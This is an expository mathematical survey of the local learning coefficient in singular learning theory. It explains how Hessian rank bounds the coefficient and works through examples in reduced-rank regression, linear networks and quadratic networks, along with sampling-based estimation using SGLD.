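# Hessian-based complexity measures and the local learning coefficient in singular models

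## Curvature, degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network's solution is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models with redundant parameters. In simple cases it equals half the number of parameters that make a difference near the solution. Researchers estimate it by sampling, randomly perturbing the trained parameters many times and recording how much the loss rises. An older way to describe the same neighbourhood uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in each direction. In textbook statistical models, the curvature is enough to work out the LLC. Working it out is harder for neural networks, because many directions in their parameter space have no curvature.

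The LLC is of interest partly for a practical reason: its estimated value jumps at certain moments as a network trains, and researchers interpret these jumps as signs that new internal structure has formed. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls the validation of this programme preliminary and notes that it has mostly involved small networks so far.

### The loss around a solution

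The values of a network's d parameters form a point w in d-dimensional space, and the loss L(w) measures how badly the network predicts with those values. The loss here is always the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct output, which covers the usual squared-error and cross-entropy losses. L(w) is the average over the whole data distribution, and L_n(w) is the same average taken over the n training examples.

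Suppose w* is a local minimum. The slope there is zero, so for a small step δ the Taylor expansion begins with the quadratic term:

L(w* + δ) = L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher.

H is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the second derivative of L with respect to w_i and w_j. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors with eigenvalues h_1, …, h_d, none of which is negative at a minimum. A step of length t from the minimum along the i-th eigenvector raises the loss by ½h_i t², plus the higher-order terms. If h_i is zero, only the higher-order terms remain, and the loss may rise like t⁴ along that line or stay exactly constant. A minimum with at least one zero eigenvalue is called degenerate.

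When every eigenvalue h_i of the Hessian H is positive, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill, for small ε, an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/h_i). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), where det H is the product of the eigenvalues. At a degenerate minimum, det H is zero and the expression diverges. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the second-order expansion then doesn't contain enough information to determine how the volume shrinks as ε decreases.

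The Fisher information matrix describes the model's predictions instead of its loss. Its (i, j) entry is the average of (∂log p/∂w_i)(∂log p/∂w_j), where p is the probability that the model gives to the output. If a direction has zero Fisher information, a tiny step along it changes no prediction to first order. Under log-loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at a global minimum where the model matches the true distribution. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) uses this identity to connect the two literatures. For squared error, the identity follows from splitting the Hessian into two parts. One part is made of products of the network's first derivatives and equals the Fisher matrix up to scale. The other multiplies the network's second derivatives by its errors, which average to zero when the network is right. The errors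 also vanish on every training example when a network fits its training data exactly, as in the setting of *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026). In other cases, the two matrices generally differ.

### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere. It is singular if either condition fails. Logistic regression with non-redundant inputs is regular, but neural networks are singular. The reason can be seen in a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ v_k·max(0, w_k·x + b_k), where each hidden unit k has n incoming weights w_k, a bias b_k and one outgoing weight v_k, and max(0, z) is the ReLU function.

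*Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* (Tavory and Feder, 2026) identifies which parameter directions lie in the null space of the Fisher matrix. If a unit's input is negative on all the data, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to any of its n + 2 parameters (n incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight) have no effect. If a unit is active, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. Each active unit therefore contributes one flat direction, and a layer with a thousand active units has at least a thousand zero eigenvalues at a perfect fit. If a unit's outgoing weight is exactly zero, changing its incoming weights and bias has no effect. Tavory and Feder stress that a small weight alone does not make a direction flat.

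Swapping two hidden units, by contrast, along with all their weights, gives a separate parameter with the same function, so a layer of k distinct units has k! copies of every solution. These copies break the one-to-one condition, but because they sit apart from one another, they do not by themselves create flat directions. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) cites a result that, for some ReLU architectures, permutation and scaling are the only transformations of the weights that preserve the function.

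*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for ReLU regression networks, the Fisher matrix is non-invertible at every nontrivial setting of the weights and the Hessian is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution.

### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

The ellipsoid formula fails at a degenerate minimum, but the volume itself still makes sense. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near w* whose loss is within ε of L(w*). Watanabe found the general form of its decay, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. As ε goes to zero,

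V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which recovers the ellipsoid. In a singular model that can represent the truth, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter whose error is half as large. When λ is low, many nearby parameters match the solution almost as well.

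A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change the Hessian's eigenvalues but not λ. Lau and colleagues show that such a change multiplies volumes by factors that stay between two fixed positive constants. These factors do not affect λ because it is an exponent.

Three losses in two parameters show what λ and m measure. Lau and colleagues use x² + y² and x²y⁴, and Levine works through x²y². All three have a minimum value of zero at the origin. The areas below are for the square −1 ≤ x, y ≤ 1, which has area 4.

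| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Area with loss below ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.00000003 |
| x²y² | 0, 0 | 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0041 |
| x²y⁴ | 0, 0 | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.080 |

For x² + y², the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε, and λ = 1, which equals d/2. For x²y⁴, the condition is |x| ≤ √ε/y². When |y| is below ε^(1/4), every x in the square satisfies it; for larger |y|, the strip of allowed x narrows as 1/y². Integrating over y gives the area in the table, which shrinks only as ε^(1/4). For x²y², the condition is |x| ≤ √ε/|y|, and the integral of 1/|y| produces a logarithm, so m = 2.

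The logarithm matters at any realistic tolerance. Between the last two columns, ε falls by a factor of 10,000. An exponent of 1/2 alone would shrink the area of the x²y² set by a factor of 100, but it shrinks by a factor of about 55. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has slope 0.43 instead of 0.5.

Near the point (1, 0), the same loss x²y² behaves like y², so λ is again 1/2 but m is 1. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and 2. Moving to the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, reduces the nonzero eigenvalue to 0 but doesn't change λ.

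Both x²y² and x²y⁴ are single products of powers, and a simple rule gives λ and m for such losses. If the loss is u_1^(2k_1)⋯u_d^(2k_d), then λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of variables can bring any analytic loss to this form locally, though the rule then needs a correction for how the change distorts volume. Finding the change of variables is the hard part. Networks have millions of parameters, and a deterministic algorithm that handles every polynomial loss in just two parameters appeared only in August 2026, in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara).

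### From volume to free energy

The LLC is also a term in a formula for Bayesian model comparison. The evidence is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on parameters, and the free energy F is its negative logarithm, so a low free energy means that the model predicted the data well. With the average restricted to a neighbourhood of w*,

F = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

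A rough argument connects this to V(ε). With n examples, a parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by u has a likelihood about e^(−nu) times the likelihood at the minimum. Only parameters whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum contribute much, and their volume is V(1/n) ≈ c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume gives the λ and m terms. In a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

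Among solutions with equal loss, the Bayesian posterior increasingly favours the one with the lowest λ as data accumulate. The expected generalisation error of Bayesian prediction is also λ/n to leading order, where λ is now the model's global coefficient. Both results are theorems about Bayesian learning. Ordinary gradient descent may similarly favour low-λ solutions, but this is still a hypothesis, for which Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and empirical support.

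### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues turned the theory into a measurement. They draw parameters w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

and compute

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where both losses are averages over the training data. The number β, set to 1/log n, acts as an inverse temperature: it softens the penalty on high loss so that the samples spread out. The localisation strength γ is the stiffness of a spring that holds them near w*. With a million examples nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 means an estimate of roughly 720.

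The formula works because of the volume law. If m = 1 and we ignore the spring, the amount of parameter space at height u above the minimum is proportional to u^(λ−1), the derivative of u^λ. Weighting it by e^(−nβu) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. With the spring, the estimate also depends on γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that under suitable conditions on γ the coefficient they recover is the true LLC.

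Drawing exact samples in millions of dimensions is out of the question, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). One step with step size η replaces w by

w + (η/2)·[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η·z.

Here L_B is the loss on a small random batch and z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise perturbs them randomly. When sampling starts at w*, the loss rises and then levels off. The experimenter discards the losses from the initial rise, averages the rest, subtracts L(w*) and multiplies the result by nβ.

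If η is too small, the chain never levels off and λ̂ is too low, while too large an η makes the values grow very large or overflow. The estimate becomes negative if the chain moves into a region of lower loss than its starting point. A stronger pull toward the starting point prevents this, but too strong a pull overwhelms the gradient, so the estimate no longer reflects the local geometry.

### The test on deep linear networks

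Checking λ̂ requires networks whose true learning coefficient is known. Deep linear networks are the largest such class. They multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Their loss is still heavily degenerate, because inserting an invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next leaves the network's function unchanged. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient at any depth.

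Lau et al. (AISTATS 2025) drew random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 hidden layers. They randomly reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the solutions more varied. On synthetic data, they ran SGLD with γ = 1 for 10,000 steps in the two smallest classes and 50,000 in the others, keeping only the last tenth of each chain. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range, whether the chain started from the true parameters or from a minimum found by ordinary training. Some chains diverged, and the step size needed retuning for each size class, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ down to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

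This is good evidence, but Hitchcock and Hoogland identified a gap in it. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all perfect solutions, so for a randomly drawn solution it is only a lower bound. They therefore constructed solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. Some were highly degenerate, in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and others were more typical, in networks of up to about 10,000. At the highly degenerate solutions, plain SGLD could give the right value on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. A variant that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients (RMSProp preconditioning) worked with a wider range of settings. In a small language model, where nobody knows the true value, plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong numbers with no obvious sign of error. The standard convergence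 proofs do not cover linear networks with more than one layer, because they limit how fast the gradient may grow, and the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which exceeds that limit when N is greater than one.

Sampling is also slow. Lau and colleagues tracked the LLC of ResNet18, an image classifier, through 30,000 training steps by running a 3,000-step sampling chain every 1,000 steps, with batches four times the size of the training batches. The measurement therefore processed about twelve times as many examples as training did.

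Second derivatives are easier to compute than the LLC. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by any vector with only a few times the computation of a gradient, and there is no sampling chain to tune. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the LLC, λ, is at least half the rank of the Hessian. But x²y² and x²y⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, while their LLCs there differ by a factor of two. For which networks and purposes are second derivatives still sufficient?

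## Hessian rank: the part of the coefficient it fixes and the part it misses

The rank r of the Hessian is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically. If every eigenvalue is positive, r equals d and the LLC is r/2 = d/2. At a degenerate minimum, r/2 is still one part of the LLC. The rest comes from the directions without curvature, which may contribute nothing or account for the whole LLC.

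### Splitting the loss in two

The splitting lemma, a theorem from singularity theory, separates the two parts. Near a minimum w* whose Hessian has rank r, there are smooth coordinates (u, v), with r numbers in u and d − r numbers in v, such that

L(w) − L(w*) = |u|² + Res(v).

Here |u|² is the sum of the squared entries of u, and Res is the residual function, which is nonnegative near the minimum. Res and its first and second derivatives are all zero at the minimum. The scale of u absorbs the sizes of the eigenvalues, so the quadratic part depends only on r.

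Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives the example (x + y)² + y⁴. Its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Setting u = x + y and v = y turns the loss into u² + v⁴, so the residual is v⁴.

The new coordinates often have to be curved, so measuring the loss along the null directions of the Hessian can give the wrong residual. For example, the Hessian of (x − y²)² at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and its null direction is the y-axis, along which the loss is y⁴. The correct residual is zero, because the loss becomes u² in the coordinates u = x − y² and v = y, and it is zero on the whole parabola x = y².

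The proof in Muta and Imaizumi shows how to get the right one. First rotate the axes so that the u directions carry all the curvature. For each small fixed v, the loss then has a single lowest point over the nearby values of u, which we can write as u = σ(v). Measure u from that point instead of from the origin. The loss is now its value at the lowest point plus a positive quadratic form in u, whose coefficients vary smoothly with position. Multiplying u by the square root of the coefficient matrix turns this form into |u|². What remains is

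Res(v) = L(σ(v), v) − L(w*).

The residual is the extra loss that remains after we move along v and the curved directions readjust. In the parabola example, x readjusts to y² and no extra loss remains.

René Thom proved the lemma for smooth functions. Greuel and Pfister (2025), in *The Splitting Lemma in any Characteristic*, prove it for convergent real power series without assuming that the critical point is isolated. This generality matters for neural networks because their rescaling symmetries connect each solution to a continuum of others. Greuel and Pfister also show that the residual is unique up to a change of coordinates in v, so its LLC does not depend on how the loss is split.

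### Half the rank plus a remainder

A smooth change of coordinates leaves λ alone, so we can compute it in the coordinates (u, v). The integral of e^(−n·loss) over a neighbourhood, with the loss measured from its minimum, shrinks like n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). For a split loss this integral is a product:

∫∫ e^(−n(|u|² + Res(v))) du dv = ∫ e^(−n|u|²) du × ∫ e^(−n·Res(v)) dv.

The u integral is proportional to n^(−r/2). The v integral shrinks with the residual's own exponent, λ(Res). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

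λ = r/2 + λ(Res).

Lin proves this addition rule for sums of squares in separate variables, and the same factorisation works for any residual. The multiplicity m equals that of the residual. For (x + y)² + y⁴, the rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Dropping y⁴ as a negligible higher-order term would give 1/2, which is a third too low.

The volume of the low-loss set cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks, so λ(Res) is never negative and r/2 ≤ λ. This lower bound is Muta and Imaizumi's theorem, and it holds at any local minimum of an analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near each point).

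For the upper bound, we need to know how slowly the residual can rise. Its Taylor series has no terms below third order, and a third-order term is impossible at a minimum. A cubic changes sign when v changes sign, so if it were positive in one direction it would be negative in the opposite one. For small steps it would outweigh everything of higher order, and the loss would drop below its minimum. The residual therefore starts at fourth order or later, and near the minimum it is at most C|v|⁴ for some constant C. The set where C|v|⁴ ≤ ε is a ball in d − r dimensions with radius proportional to ε^(1/4), so its volume is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4). The residual's low-loss set contains this ball, which means that λ(Res) is at most (d − r)/4. Together,

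r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The upper end simplifies to (d + r)/4. Lin derived it in 2010 for losses that are sums of squares, with a different method that uses the exponents in the Taylor series.

The Hessian rank alone cannot give a tighter lower or upper bound on λ. The losses |u|² and |u|² + |v|⁴ both have rank r, but the first has λ = r/2, the lower bound, and the second has λ = (d + r)/4, the upper bound.

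The bounds are useful when few eigenvalues are zero. Each curved direction adds exactly 1/2 to λ, and each direction without curvature adds between 0 and 1/4. If the Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters has one million zero eigenvalues, λ lies between 49.5 million and 49.75 million. That range would be narrow enough for many purposes, and computing it would take only linear algebra.

If most eigenvalues are zero, the bounds barely constrain λ. With d = 10⁸ and r = 10⁴, they allow λ to be anywhere from 5,000 to about 25 million. Large networks are often nearer to this case. When a network fits its training data exactly under squared error, the Hessian of the training loss is a sum of one rank-one matrix per example and output, so its rank is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. Such a network with 100 million parameters, one output and a million training examples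 has at least 99 million zero eigenvalues, so the interval for λ is at least 24.75 million wide.

*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an example where λ takes many values while the rank stays fixed. A network with one hidden neuron and the activation z^p computes b·(ax)^p. With a target of zero, its loss is proportional to a^(2p)b². The Hessian at the origin is zero for every p, so with d = 2 the bounds on λ are 0 and 1/2. λ is 1/(2p), which equals the upper bound when p = 1, falls to 1/10 when p = 5, and approaches zero as p grows.

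Knowing a network's symmetries narrows the interval. If g coordinates can be chosen so that the loss does not depend on them, the residual varies with at most d − g − r coordinates, and the upper bound falls to r/2 + (d − g − r)/4. Graziani proves this for networks with polynomial activations, where g is the dimension of the symmetry group. The result applies at parameters that every non-trivial symmetry moves. This excludes, for example, parameters where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, because rescaling that neuron leaves them unchanged.

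In practice, relying on both bounds requires a smooth loss and the exact Hessian rank r. The function |x|³ has two continuous derivatives and a zero Hessian at the origin, but its λ is 1/3, above the 1/4 that the upper bound would allow. ReLU networks have kinks, so neither proof covers them automatically. People who compute eigenvalues usually count those above a threshold, and this numerical rank may leave out small positive ones. Such an undercount only weakens the lower bound, but it can make the upper bound false. For the loss 10⁻¹²·x², λ is 1/2, but treating its eigenvalue as zero would give an upper bound of 1/4.

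### A spare hidden unit

Muta and Imaizumi analyse a network small enough to split by hand, with three inputs, two linear hidden units and ten outputs. A 2-by-3 matrix V holds the incoming weights and a 10-by-2 matrix U holds the outgoing ones, so the network has d = 26 parameters. The target copies the first input to the first output and sets the other outputs to zero. Its matrix T has rank one, so a single hidden unit would be enough. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the loss is the sum of the squared entries of UV − T. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression.

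Suppose one unit does the copying and the other is spare. The spare unit has no effect on the output if its incoming weights, its outgoing weights, or both are zero, so the network computes the same function in all three cases.

When both sets of weights are zero, the Hessian has rank 12, the number of free parameters in a 10-by-3 matrix of rank one. The residual, up to constant factors, is |a|²|b|², where a is roughly the spare unit's outgoing weights and b its incoming weights. The vector a has nine coordinates instead of ten, and b has two instead of three, because the working unit can compensate for whatever the spare unit adds along the first output or the first input. The remaining 26 − 12 − 11 = 3 directions are exactly flat.

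To find λ for this residual, it helps to use an equivalent definition: λ is the value of z at which the integral of (loss)^(−z) near the minimum first becomes infinite. For |a|²|b|² the integral is a product,

∫ |a|^(−2z) da × ∫ |b|^(−2z) db.

In k dimensions, an integral of this kind diverges at z = k/2. The a integral diverges at 4.5 and the b integral at 1, so their product diverges at 1. Lin proves the general rule that the product takes the smaller of the two coefficients, and that if they tie, their multiplicities add. Here λ(Res) = 1, so λ = 6 + 1 = 7. The nine outgoing coordinates do not affect this number because most of the low-loss volume lies where the two incoming coordinates are small.

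The other two cases follow from the same residual. If the outgoing weights are non-zero, |a|² is close to a positive constant and |b|² becomes a quadratic term, which adds 2 to the rank and 1 to λ. If the incoming weights are non-zero instead, |a|² becomes the quadratic term, which adds 9 to the rank and 4.5 to λ.

| Spare unit's weights | Rank r | Lower bound r/2 | λ | Upper bound (d + r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
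| Incoming zero, outgoing non-zero | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Incoming non-zero, outgoing zero | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
| Both zero | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

Muta and Imaizumi computed the Hessian eigenvalues numerically and found a gap between r and 2λ only when both sets of weights are zero. If the outgoing weights in the top row shrink to zero, the rank drops from 14 to 12 but λ stays at 7. Someone tracking half the rank would think the solution had become simpler, although the exponent in the volume law does not change. Leaving out the three flat directions lowers the upper bound in the last row from 9.5 to 8.75.

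The paper's other worked example is a linear network with three weight matrices and a target of zero. It has five inputs, hidden layers of width three and two, and one output. At each of the minima considered, one matrix is zero and the other two have full rank. According to the paper's formula, λ is 1 if the zero matrix is the output matrix, 3/2 if it is the middle one and 5/2 if it is the input matrix. Each value is half the rank of the Hessian. The experimental section gives 1/2 instead of 1, which must be a mistake because the Hessian in that case has rank 2, so a λ of 1/2 would contradict the theorem that the experiment illustrates.

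### When rank gives the wrong order

Hessian rank can mislead even when researchers only want to know which of two solutions is simpler. In four dimensions, the loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ + w₄⁴ has rank 0 at the origin and λ = 4 × 1/4 = 1, while the loss w₁² has rank 1 and λ = 1/2. The sum of fourth powers is simpler by rank but more complex by λ, because its low-loss volume shrinks faster as the loss threshold approaches zero.

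Suppose two solutions A and B of the same model have Hessian ranks r_A < r_B. The two bounds guarantee that B's λ is at least as large as A's only if B's lower bound is at least A's upper bound, which requires r_B ≥ (d + r_A)/2. For a model with d = 10⁸ parameters and r_A = 10⁴, r_B would have to be at least 50,005,000.

The reversal also occurs between two solutions that describe the same data equally well. Lin studies a model for a 3×3 table that classifies 132 patients with schizophrenia by how often relatives visited them and how long they took to recover. The model assumes two hidden classes of patient, with visits and recovery time independent within each class. It has nine parameters, one for the share of patients in a class and two for each variable in each class.

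Suppose that visits and recovery time are unrelated, so that one class would be enough. The model can represent this with two identical classes. The rank is then 4, and the residual is again equivalent to |a|²|b|², now with two coordinates in each factor. Because the factors have the same number of coordinates, λ = 2 + 1 = 3 and m = 2. The model can also leave one class empty. If the profile of the empty class differs from that of the other class in both variables, the rank is 5 and λ is 5/2. (The share of patients in the empty class is at the edge of its allowed range, which removes part of the nearby volume but does not change the exponent.) The solution with an empty class has the higher rank but the lower λ, so with enough data the Bayesian posterior concentrates around it.

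Linear networks can do the same. A linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 10-by-10 matrices U and V, so d = 200. With a target of zero, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of UV. The table compares four minima, and the network computes the zero function at each of them.

| Minimum | Rank r | Lower bound r/2 | λ | Upper bound (d + r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 and V = 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 50 |
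| U of rank 7, V = 0 | 70 | 35 | 39.5 | 67.5 |
| U and V both of rank 5, UV = 0 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 68.75 |
| U invertible, V = 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

When U is invertible (the bottom row), the loss is comparable to the sum of the squares of V's 100 entries, so r = 100 and λ = 50.

At the origin, the loss is a fourth-order polynomial and the Hessian is zero. Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula for reduced-rank regression gives λ as half the smallest value of 10j + (10 − j)² for whole numbers j from 0 to 10. The smallest value is 75, at j = 5, so λ = 37.5. Each j corresponds to a family of minima that reaches the origin, in which U has rank 10 − j and V has rank j. The expression counts the independent directions that lead out of the family, so for j = 5 the other 125 dimensions lie within it. At a typical member of this family, the loss curves along all 75 directions, and half the Hessian rank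 equals λ. At the origin, all 75 of those non-zero eigenvalues are gone, but λ is still 37.5.

The minimum in the remaining row has a smaller Hessian rank than the minimum where both matrices have rank 5, but a larger λ. With U of rank 7 and V = 0, the loss is quadratic in seventy entries of V, which contribute 70/2 = 35 to λ. The rest of the loss is the sum of the squared entries of a product of a 3-by-3 and a 3-by-10 matrix. The same formula with these sizes gives this part a coefficient of 9/2, which corresponds to setting the nine entries of the smaller matrix to zero. Therefore λ = 35 + 4.5 = 39.5.

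### The cost of finding the remainder

Better bounds need higher derivatives. Let e_i be the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues h_i, and let v be a direction without curvature. Write D³L[e_i, v, v] for the third derivative of the loss taken once along e_i and twice along v, and D⁴L[v, v, v, v] for the fourth derivative along v. Minimising the Taylor series over the curved directions gives the fourth-order part of the residual:

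(1/24)·D⁴L[v, v, v, v] − Σ (D³L[e_i, v, v])² / (8h_i).

The sum over curved directions is the loss that their readjustment saves. For (x − y²)², the two terms are both y⁴ and cancel.

If this expression is positive for every non-zero v, the residual grows at least as fast as a multiple of |v|⁴, and λ equals the upper bound (d + r)/4. This never happens in networks with continuous symmetries, because a flat direction makes the expression zero. If the expression is zero for every v, the residual starts at sixth order or later, and the upper bound tightens to r/2 + (d − r)/6. If it is zero for some non-zero v but not all, λ depends on the geometry of the zero set of a fourth-degree polynomial in d − r variables. With 1,000 such variables, the polynomial has about 42 billion coefficients.

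Knowing the architecture can replace some of this computation. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function. One example is a network with one input, 100 tanh units and one output, where the target is zero and all 200 weights are zero. The Hessian has rank 0, so the rank bounds allow any λ from 0 to 50. The network computes Σ a_k·tanh(b_k x), and the Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers. The output therefore stays near zero only if the sums Σ a_k b_k, Σ a_k b_k³, Σ a_k b_k⁵ and so on all stay small.

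Kurumadani describes the bound as a shopping problem, in which one selects these sums in order of increasing power of b. The powers of the selected sums can add up to at most the number of incoming weights, and the number of sums selected cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights. Each selected sum adds 1/2 to the bound. Here there are 100 incoming weights, and the powers 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 add up to exactly 100. This allows ten sums, so λ is at most 5. For networks with one input, the bound agrees with values that earlier work calculated exactly.

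With more inputs, the bound can be too high. It gives the correct value of 7 for the spare hidden unit with all its weights at zero. At the origin of the 10-by-10 linear network, though, λ is 37.5 and the bound is 50, no better than the bound from the rank. The rule assumes that one of the two matrices keeps full rank as the weights approach zero, so it leaves out the larger family in which both have rank 5.

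λ can be calculated exactly when the residual depends on very few coordinates. The splitting lemma lets the two-parameter algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues apply to a model with any number of parameters, as long as its residual matches a polynomial in two variables up to a smooth positive factor. But the spare unit in a 26-parameter network already produces a residual with eleven coordinates, which is tractable only because it is a product of two simple factors. If every direction without curvature is exactly flat, no further calculation is needed, since the residual is zero and λ is half the rank.

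## Networks in which half the Hessian rank is the exact answer

Half the Hessian rank equals the LLC when the minima near w* form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, the number of zero eigenvalues. This is the Morse–Bott condition. The loss is then constant along the surface and quadratic across it.

In the coordinates from the splitting lemma, the loss above its minimum is |u|² + Res(v), so every minimum near w* has u = 0. The points with u = 0 form a surface of dimension d − r. If the minima also have dimension d − r, they fill this surface near w*, so the residual is zero and λ = r/2, with m = 1 when r > 0. For an analytic loss the converse also holds, because a residual that is not identically zero has a positive learning coefficient, which raises λ above r/2.

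A network with one input x, one linear hidden unit and one output computes ab·x, where a and b are its weights. If the target is c·x, the loss is proportional to (ab − c)². For c = 1, the minima form the two smooth branches of a hyperbola, the Hessian has rank 1 at every minimum, and λ = 1/2, which is half the rank. For c = 0, the loss is proportional to a²b², the same form as the earlier x²y² example. The condition then fails only at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross and half the rank is lower than λ.

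Half the Hessian rank can differ from λ even when the minima form a smooth set, if the loss rises too slowly away from that set. For example, the minima of y⁴ in two parameters form a straight line, but the Hessian there has two zero eigenvalues instead of one. Half its rank is therefore 0, while λ is 1/4.

### Removing the redundant coordinates

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition to find λ by counting coordinates. Suppose the loss depends on the parameters only through s new coordinates, and small changes to the parameters can move these coordinates in every direction. The paper proves that λ is then the same in both sets of coordinates. If the Hessian in the new coordinates is invertible, λ = s/2. In the example above, the only new coordinate is the product ab. Its derivatives with respect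 to a and b are b and a, which are both zero only at the origin, so the method works everywhere else.

The easiest case is a linearised network. The neural tangent kernel approximation treats a network's output, while the parameters stay close to their initial values, as roughly its initial output plus φ(x)·θ, where φ(x) is the gradient of the output at initialisation and θ is the change in the parameters. In this linear model, any θ that changes no prediction at first order changes none at all, so the minima form a flat subspace. λ is half the rank of the average of φφᵀ over the data, weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The original network can have a different λ. For example, linearising the network ab at the origin gives a constant function with λ = 0, although the network itself has λ = 1/2.

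The next case is the lazy regime, in which the incoming weights stay fixed at their random initial values and only the outgoing weights learn. Let F be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per example and one column per hidden unit. Each of the p outputs has its own set of outgoing weights, which can change that output in rank(F) independent ways, so

λ = ½ · p · rank(F).

Cullen and colleagues apply this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later. Their networks learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The input has 2p entries, with a single 1 in each half to mark the two numbers, and the output has p entries. The main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units. The random features are then linearly independent, so rank(F) = 1,024 and λ = 27,136, half the number of outgoing weights.

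### Quadratic networks

The paper's main formulas are for networks whose activation function is z². Here d is the number of inputs instead of the number of parameters. With one output, the network computes

Σ v_j(w_j·x + b_j)² + c = xᵀQx + 2t·x + s,

where Q = Σ v_j w_j w_jᵀ. Only the matrix Q, the vector t and the number s affect the predictions.

With four inputs and two hidden units, there are 13 parameters: four incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight for each unit, plus the constant c. If the two incoming weight vectors are linearly independent and neither outgoing weight is zero, Q is a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix of rank two. Such matrices have seven free parameters. The vector t must be a combination of w_1 and w_2, which adds two, and s adds one. The total is 10, so λ = 5. The other three directions are flat. Two each rescale one unit, and the third mixes the two units without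 changing their sum.

The inputs must also vary enough to reveal all 10 directions. In the paper's example they lie on the unit sphere, where xᵀx is always 1, so adding the identity matrix to Q and subtracting 1 from s changes no prediction. This doesn't reduce the 10 directions here, because two hidden units cannot produce that change in Q. A network with four or more units can, if Q has full rank. Its 15 coefficients then give only 14 independent directions on the sphere, and λ is 7 instead of 7.5.

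For p outputs and no biases, the formula is

λ = ½ · min(K(p + d − 1), p·d(d + 1)/2).

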